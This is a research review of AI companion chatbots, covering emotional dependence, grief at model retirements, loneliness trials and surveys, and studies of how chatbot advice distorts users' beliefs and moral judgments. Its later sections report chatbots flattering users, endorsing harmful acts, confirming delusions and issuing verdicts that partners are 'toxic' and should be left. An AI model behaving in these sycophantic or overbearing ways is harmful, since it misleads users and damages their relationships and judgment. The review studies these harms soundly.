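In this example, about 25 in 100 people with a warm chatbot show the pattern, but 21 in 100 would have shown it with a reserved one. The warmth therefore adds one case for every 23 people, which is only a small part of all cases.

The effect was larger when people discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, which is closer to how people use a companion. The odds ratio was 1.70 compared with debating policy with a reserved chatbot, and the number needed to harm was 11, or about nine extra people in every hundred. The statistical support was stronger for this comparison (p = 0.002) than for warmth alone (p = 0.025). Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values and put the result for warmth alone at the usual threshold of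 0.05.

"Harm" is also a strong word for what the trial measured. The participants came from the general population, and nobody diagnosed them with anything. The trial measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and some people may have been sad that an enjoyable paid study was ending. Random assignment accounts for this in comparisons between doses, but not in the rise in distress across all groups. Participants also earned £12 an hour and a bonus for each completed week, so their regular returns are weak evidence that they would have come back unpaid.

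In the single-session group, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than those who had talked to a reserved one, which helps to show that repetition matters. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so differences between the two studies could reflect who joined each.

### One year later

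In 2024, researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached, but neither group became measurably more dependent. Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of these people a year later for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). They found no detectable difference between the groups in dependence, loneliness or problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives.

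This counts against a strong form of path dependence, in which a few good weeks set people on a course they can't easily leave. A weaker form could still be true, because a sample of 114 is too small to detect an effect of four extra people in a hundred, and people in the comparison group could have started using AI support on their own during the year. The 35 people who did not return were also younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned, so the follow-up may have missed some of the people most at risk.

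People's reasons for using AI did predict problematic use. Those who had reported any wish to escape from stress or relieve loneliness scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, and 52% of the link between escape and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22% and 17%. Even among people drawn to AI for practical reasons, emotional use accounted for almost all of the link with later problems, much as Shi and colleagues would expect.

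The size of the link between emotional use and problematic use is uncertain. Suh and colleagues measured both in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The two measures also overlap, because the first covers using AI to manage feelings and the second includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Distress at losing access is one of the criteria for emotional dependence, and companies have repeatedly changed or withdrawn companions that people were attached to. In February 2023, Replika's owner, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active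 users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn it more than any other technology.

ChatGPT users had a similar experience in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The Decoder reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the movement and found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend. *Abrupt Termination*, in the clinician's newsletter inbetweenminds, notes that OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

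Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a Harvard study that compared the two events. De Freitas and his team classified 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

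The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the change in mood. But people who post on a forum about a chatbot are probably among its keenest users, and their posts are not clinical assessments. Some of the anger may be ordinary annoyance at losing a feature, although that would not explain why people wrote about a chatbot as if it were a person who had died.

Interviews suggest that such distress is common among users who are already attached. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues interviewed 52 Chinese users who confided in an AI or saw it as a friend or partner. Thirty-three described negative reactions to losing access to the AI or to its forgetting their shared history.

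Distress at losing an AI companion does not by itself show dependence, because people also grieve for a companion that was still doing them good. To identify dependence, researchers would have to measure how much the companion helped users before the loss, then follow them long enough to see whether they did better or worse without it.

### The power this gives providers

De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. In his view, the danger is that users become vulnerable to the company's later decisions. A provider can change a companion's personality overnight or shut it down, and a user who would mourn the companion has more reason than a casual customer to accept a higher price.

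*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users tried to preserve a companion by writing instructions for how it should behave, or by moving it to another company's platform. Neither method restores the model they had been talking to. Providers do sometimes yield to attached users, as when the #Keep4o protest won GPT-4o a reprieve of about six months.

That reprieve also shows how attachment can make safer design harder. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. A company that makes a flattering chatbot more honest may hurt the users most attached to it, but if the company gives in to them, the flattery remains. Regulators face a similar problem, as the Italian intervention over Replika showed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that more companions will end as governments require protections for vulnerable users, but found no platform that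 had deliberately designed how a relationship should end.

### What dependence scales measure

Most research on AI dependence relies on questionnaires that define dependence differently. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies, 20 of them on college or university students. Some treated dependence as compulsive use, some as relying on AI to think, and some as an emotional bond. Six set out to study emotional dependence, but the reviewers judged from the questions that only one had mainly measured it. Four had used questions about addictive behaviour.

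One scale in the review combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a statement about preferring ChatGPT for finding information. A student who likes ChatGPT as a search tool could score points on the same scale as someone in love with it. Researchers have also borrowed items from scales for social media, smartphones and fast food. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also warns that self-developed scales may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool.

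None of the three measures below covers all the criteria for emotional dependence. The first is the shortened Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale that Suh and colleagues used. The second is the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, a 20-item questionnaire that Chen and colleagues tested on 673 Chinese users.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, shortened | Preoccupation, interference with sleep and tasks, hiding one's use, seeking relief from anxiety | Distress without access, failed attempts to cut down |
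| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | How real the bond feels, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy | Whether the bond does the user any good |
| Kirk and colleagues' dependency pattern | Weekly sadness when conversations end, daily ratings of liking | Loss of control, damage to daily life |

Users' own idea of dependence differs from the one that existing scales measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly meant that they used AI constantly and handed tasks over to it, and some felt that their own abilities were fading. When asked about using AI to manage feelings, they typically disagreed mildly, so few seem to have had emotional dependence in mind.

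Sources also disagree about whether the bond is an attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that companions provoke attachment especially strongly. Neuroscience News, reporting on a scale that measures anxiety and avoidance towards AI, more cautiously notes that sensible answers about an AI to questions written for human relationships do not necessarily show that the user is attached to it. The grief after updates is better evidence of attachment than any of these scales, because it followed a real loss.

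The case for addiction is weaker. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses accounts from people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots and identifies three types: escapist role-play, bonds with simulated companions, and endless pursuit of information. These accounts can't show how common the problem is. Scores on addiction-style scales tend to rise with depression and loneliness, but Dagnino and colleagues caution that it is unclear which causes which. They also object that most of these scales assume problematic AI use works like gambling or gaming, which researchers still need to test. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews possible mechanisms for compulsive use but does not treat it as an established diagnosis.

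Severe problems were also rare in the one-year follow-up. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use, and no one's answers averaged as high as "somewhat agree". Kirk and colleagues point to another difference from drugs and gambling. A larger dose of those typically makes dependence worse, but in their trial the most relationship-seeking chatbot produced less attachment than the moderate one.

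## What sustained use does to well-being and human relationships

Evidence on whether chatbots make users happier or less lonely varies with the length of the study. Experiments lasting minutes find relief, randomised trials lasting weeks mostly find no lasting effect, and surveys spanning a year find slightly lower well-being among heavy users of companions. Researchers assign people to use a chatbot in the experiments and trials but not in the surveys, so it is hard to tell from the surveys whether companions lower well-being or heavy users already differed from other people.

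### Relief from a short conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments on short-term relief from loneliness. In one, each person spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but believed it was human. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect size, d, is the drop in loneliness divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

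| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| AI companion believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The AI companion helped about as much as the other participant did, but that participant was a stranger from a paid online panel, which is a low standard for human company. The groups were also small, because the researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. Most of the 305 had failed one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included people who had failed it.

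A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what makes talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness. Participants talked for 15 minutes to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a caring companion, act as a formal assistant, or help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, while the restricted chatbot had no effect. The companion's advantage was d = 0.38 over the assistant and d = 0.50 over the restricted chatbot. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the restricted chatbot. These ratings accounted for more of the difference in relief than ratings of the chatbot's competence did.

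In a separate experiment, the same team had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Among the 314 people who finished, loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and 30.7 after. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, but no faster among people with the companion, so each session seems to have brought relief that did not build up. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots also briefly lifted mood but brought no lasting gains.

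### Trials lasting several weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychology researcher at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot named Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%.

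*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam did less to relieve loneliness than the human partners did, even though it showed more empathy and students were in a less negative mood right after texting it. Students showed Sam much less empathy than they showed each other, and the researchers suspect that people also need to give support to feel connected. A fellow student can also offer practical things, such as an invitation to a study group. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details with their partners, while very few kept talking to Sam.

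The comparison somewhat favoured the human partners, who had met briefly in the laboratory. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about very lonely people.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant effect on social health or relationships with other people. They assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days.

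Some studies of this length have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app. That difference could come from having any new daily activity, which Li's journal and Guingrich and Graziano's word games were meant to control for. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a Korean study that reported a 15% drop in loneliness and an 18% drop in social anxiety among students who used a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks. If those figures are before-and-after changes, part of the drop may have nothing to do with the chatbot, since loneliness also fell in De Freitas and colleagues' control group.

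### The four-week ChatGPT trial

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran the 981-person trial in which Shi and colleagues later found a growing preference for confiding in AI. Fang's team randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Over four weeks, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, about 11 per person per day. The team tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

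In the revised paper, neither the version nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. So people's stated preference for confiding in AI shifted without a detectable change in their loneliness. The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every group used it.

The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, instead reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, that this advantage faded with heavy use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. Articles that rely on the first version may still present these findings as effects of voice and topic.

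Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers asked for about five minutes of use a day, and participants chose whether to continue beyond that. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

A hypothetical example shows how large such a gap can be even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants have a bad month and end it with a loneliness score of 60, while the other 800 end it at 40. Half of the people having a bad month become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. The heavy users are then 100 people at 60 and 80 people at 40, who average about 51, while the light users average about 42. Heavy users are therefore about 9 points lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial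 would not remove the gap if the bad month began afterwards.

OpenAI, whose staff co-authored the trial, also studied its ordinary users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, 2025) reports an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The link with heavy use has the same weakness as in the trial. The concentration of emotional use also matters for interpreting the trials. If one person in a hundred uses ChatGPT as a close confidant, a random sample of 981 people includes about ten such users, too few to move an average much.

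### Twelve months in four countries

Surveys can follow people for longer without changing their habits. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They checked whether loneliness in one survey predicted chatbot use in the next, four months later, and whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness.

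The link between chatbot use and loneliness depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, the link ran in both directions. More isolated people later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who used them more later felt more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

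Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, so she wouldn't expect chatbot use to reshape it within months. That is plausible, but the finding of harm still rests on one question in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory, and they urge caution about strong conclusions.

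*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the study's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, but this included asking for advice on life decisions, so many may not have treated the chatbot as a companion. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups and house moves, which could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not turn to chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use, although subtler changes, such as a friend drifting away, could still affect both.

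### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether companions lower well-being by taking up time that people would have spent with each other. They surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far users had built chatbots into their daily lives, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them.

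People's chatbot habits mostly lasted. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start disclosed more and sought more companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for initial levels of both. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217.

Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. People who were still heavy users at follow-up did have lower well-being, and they also spent less time with other people in person. The researchers estimated the path through human contact by multiplying two associations, both in standard deviations (SD):

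path through human contact = (use → contact) × (contact → well-being) ≈ −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user whose intensity of use is one standard deviation (SD) above average would have well-being about 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 49th. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reduced contact accounts for less than a third of the link between intensity of use and well-being, although they conclude that it mainly explains why use is linked to well-being. The remaining association was larger, at −0.06, but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.074).

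A bigger problem is that the order of events is unclear, because the researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would give the same answers as someone who neglected friends for it.

Only 37.1% of the original participants returned, many of the others because they had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. To correct for this, the researchers used a method devised by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers at the start and their record on Prolific. From this they calculated the inverse Mills ratio:

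λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the person's estimated chance of returning, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Someone with an 80% chance gets a λ of 0.35, and someone with a 10% chance gets 1.75. Including λ in the main analysis lets the researchers estimate how much people who returned despite a low estimated chance differ from the rest, and adjust for it. The method works best when something affects whether people return but not how they feel. In this study, a long record of approved tasks on Prolific strongly predicted returning and probably has little to do with well-being. But the correction can't show what happened to the 743 people who left, and it relies on assumptions about them that nobody can check.

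Another paper from the same Stanford University group, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, used a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, first reported in *The Rise of AI Companions*. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intensive use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. People who disclosed more to chatbots also had lower well-being, although disclosure between people is usually associated with higher well-being. Across all users, however, more intensive use at first appeared to go with higher well-being, and people who found their use meaningful did well.

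A survey taken at a single point in time can't show what came first, and distressed people have more distress to disclose. The samples in both papers were Character.AI users recruited through Prolific and may well overlap, so the papers shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

### Smaller surveys point in both directions

Other surveys mostly find weak or mixed links. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), people who had longer sessions with companions were slightly lonelier (r = 0.101), but people who used them more often were not. Session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social network and problematic use mattered more.

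Some surveys distinguish between using AI for companionship and depending on it emotionally. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, but among users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by AI tended to be less lonely later, but they also tended to be more anxious about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

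Lonely people may also gain the most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive association between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. Stanford's results for people with few confidants suggest the opposite. Having few confidants is different from feeling lonely, and Japanese users may choose different products and use them differently, but nobody has reconciled the two findings.

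### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. Surveys, by contrast, depend on what people remember and are willing to report. The paper appeared at CHI 2026, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. It is a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers tried to imitate an experiment without assigning anyone to use Replika.

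They matched 1,984 Replika users with three groups of Reddit users who had previously posted about similar things, in similar language and at a similar rate. One group posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third did not post about AI assistants. The researchers then estimated the difference in differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

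The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trends that affect everyone on Reddit. Software trained on mental-health forums classified the posts. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, all of which are statistically significant.

| Share of posts with signs of | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
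|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people, which the researchers consider a mixed or positive sign. The results for anxiety differed between comparison groups.

In the paper's averages, language expressing loneliness hardly changed among Replika users. The gap in these figures appeared because such language fell in all three comparison groups. Suicidal language, however, increased among Replika users while it fell in the other groups.

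Matching could account for some of this. To find matches for lonely Replika users, the researchers had to pick people from the other forums who had written unusually lonely posts that year. If those people were having a bad year, their posts would have become less lonely anyway. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

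The date of someone's first post in a Replika forum also only roughly indicates when they began using the app. Some may have used it for months and joined the forum only when something went wrong, such as the removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. People in a forum about companionship also have more reason to write about loneliness, regardless of how lonely they are. In Aalto University's news article on the study, the researchers stress that the findings don't definitively show whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

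### Signs of harm inside conversations

Unlike average scores, chat transcripts can show how people rely on a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California and Zhejiang University, sets out a taxonomy of relational risks. The paper distinguishes overreliance, a pattern in how someone uses a companion, from relational harm, a bad consequence of the relationship. In this taxonomy, reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgment.

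Five annotators applied the scheme to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They found at least one of 14 overreliance behaviours in 63.2% of conversations, but observable harm in only 10.5%, or about 12 conversations. Overreliance appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, and no single behaviour reliably accompanied harm. The researchers therefore recommend that companies respond to patterns that recur and combine rather than to isolated messages.

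The 63.2% does not estimate how many users are dependent, because a single message is enough to put a conversation in this group. Long conversations have more chances to contain such a message, and people who donate their chats may differ from those who keep them private. The 10.5% could be too low, since transcripts rarely show when a user didn't call a friend. It could also include harm that would have happened without the companion.

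*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a separate project at Carnegie Mellon University that aims to detect such patterns as they form. The researchers plan to study court documents from cases of alleged harm and to simulate long relationships between chatbots and artificial users. Court cases can show how a relationship escalated, but they over-represent the worst outcomes. Simulations would let developers test a chatbot without exposing people to it, if the artificial users become attached the way real people do.

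### Displacement, selection or both

Companions may make people lonelier by displacing human contact, or lonely people may choose companions. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, both measures of loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and the users Yuan and colleagues interviewed often started while lonely or grieving. This would also explain why people who choose to use chatbots heavily look worse off, while people assigned to use them in experiments mostly do not.

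The trials don't rule out displacement, however, because they involved little chatbot use. Guingrich and Graziano required only ten minutes a day, or three and a half hours in total, which is hardly enough to displace a friendship. Someone who spends every evening with a companion gives up much more time. Li's trial suggests what that person could lose, since students gained something from a stranger that they did not gain from Sam. Even if a chatbot has no direct effect on loneliness, it can leave someone lonelier by replacing a person who would have reduced it.

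Aalto researcher Talayeh Aledavood describes a subtler form of displacement in the university's article. She says that unconditional support from a companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which take effort and can go wrong. The students who felt supported by AI but grew more anxious about people fit this idea. Zhang and colleagues point out that friends and relatives would lose company too, a loss that studies of users' own well-being would not measure.

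The Association for Psychological Science describes a study of audio recordings that estimated people spoke 28% fewer words a day in 2019 than in 2005. Modern AI companions didn't exist yet, so they can't have caused this drop in human contact, but the drop may have left more people wanting a companion.

Some uses of AI encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them prepared for it with AI. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation. Several companion users in the Aalto interviews had also rehearsed conversations with AI.

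Selection and displacement probably both occur, in that lonely people turn to AI companions and some of them then see less of other people. Folk and Dunn's results for emotional isolation fit both effects, but their results for social connection support only selection. If displacement happens, its average effect over a year appears small. It may be much larger for people with few others to turn to, and Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

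A trial could settle more of this by asking randomly chosen regular users to cut down for several months and recording their human contact throughout. If companions displace people, those who cut down should see more of other people and then feel less lonely. If instead loneliness leads people to use companions, cutting down should make little difference or leave them lonelier.

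## How AI advice distorts moral judgment

People who see less of their friends have fewer people to tell them when they are wrong. If an AI companion takes over that role and agrees too readily, their sense of right and wrong may drift. Chat transcripts show that some users ask for moral verdicts and accept them, and experiments show that one conversation can shift a person's judgment. There is less evidence that such shifts last or change what people do.

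### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distortion, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest.

First, a chatbot might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when it is really a forest with endangered species, leaving him with a false belief but intact values. Second, he might know what the forest contains, but the chatbot might push him, without his noticing, to believe that economic needs should override environmental protection. That value judgment would not be his own. Third, he might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask the chatbot to write his public comment because he is short of time. If the comment misstates his position, his action conflicts with his values. Each distortion could also happen in the opposite direction, for instance if a chatbot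 pushed a supporter of the project to oppose it.

Someone could discover the false belief by surveying the land, and the bad comment by reading the draft carefully. There is no comparable check for a distorted value judgment, because the only standard is what the person would endorse on reflection.

### 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for all three distortions in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model first discarded conversations with no real bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each distortion in the remaining conversations on a four-level scale.

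| Level | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | AI helps users clarify their own values | User decides, and AI helps with minor or technical tasks |
| Mild | AI lets a small factual error pass | User sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority | User asks for input on minor decisions |
| Moderate | AI validates questionable beliefs | User regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | User hands over some significant decisions |
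| Severe | AI confirms delusions or makes up information | User systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | User hands over many decisions across areas of life |

These levels measure only the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, which creates a risk even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

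Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and between 10,000 and 76,000 with severe potential for distorted value judgments.

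About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall averages therefore understate the risk for people who use Claude as a companion, since they are more likely to talk about relationships than code.

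The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, even small errors could greatly inflate their rate. Wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would alone produce a rate of 0.05%. The rates could also be too low, because the first screening step lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Other chatbots, with different users and personalities, may have quite different rates.

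The risk may also be growing. In the separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

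### Asking for a verdict

Sharma and colleagues also had Claude summarise 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. In nearly all of them, the user asked for a verdict with questions such as "am I wrong". The chatbot's most common response was to judge someone's character, followed by telling the user what to do. Most of the people it judged were in the user's life.

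In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, the chatbot called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, based only on the users' accounts. Users rarely challenged it, and some ended relationships because of its judgments.

These conversations usually stayed steady, with users returning for another verdict on the same situation. Conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate, as users built each new claim on the last one the chatbot had confirmed.

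When users delegated actions to the chatbot, it often wrote entire messages for them. Some asked it what to say across 50 or more exchanges, and it told them how many hours to wait before replying. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on and then regretted it, typically with reactions like "It wasn't me."

### The link with emotional dependence

Sharma and colleagues rated four other features of each conversation they expected to make distortion more likely: attachment to the AI, dependency on it, vulnerability (such as a mental-health crisis) and "authority projection", which means treating the AI as a superior whose guidance is final. The more severe any of these was, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Signs that distortion had actually happened were also more frequent, most of all with attachment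 and authority projection.

This is the most direct measurement of a link between emotional dependence and distorted judgment, but it is a correlation, and a crisis such as a collapsing marriage could cause both. The analysis also combined all three distortions, so it didn't measure the link for value judgments alone.

Part of the link may come from how the researchers measured it. One model rated everything from the same transcript, and some of the definitions overlap. For example, telling the chatbot "you know better than me" meets the description of moderate authority projection and could easily also count as leaving a moral judgment to the AI.

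### Why the study found no distorted values

In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs of a distorted action. Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual value distortion.

The study's method could easily have missed distorted moral judgments. A case counted only if the user showed the distortion within the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. Suppose a chatbot persuades Ruta that she owes her sister nothing. For this to count, she would have to notice the change, decide it was a mistake, and return to the same chat to say so. If the chatbot had fully persuaded her, she would see nothing to complain about. Distorted factual beliefs are easier to detect because a user may say that the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to him, and the rater can see that the conspiracy is implausible.

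The same markers did flag some cases of value distortion in the conversations that users had rated, which may over-represent problems. The zero therefore doesn't show that it is absent, and the study can't establish how common it is.

### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Experiments can detect changes that users don't notice, by comparing people who received different advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

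- On 3,027 open requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers had chosen only posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster, so the human rate was zero by design.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

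The study's headline finding is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That number matches the average of the three results, which suggests it is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio.

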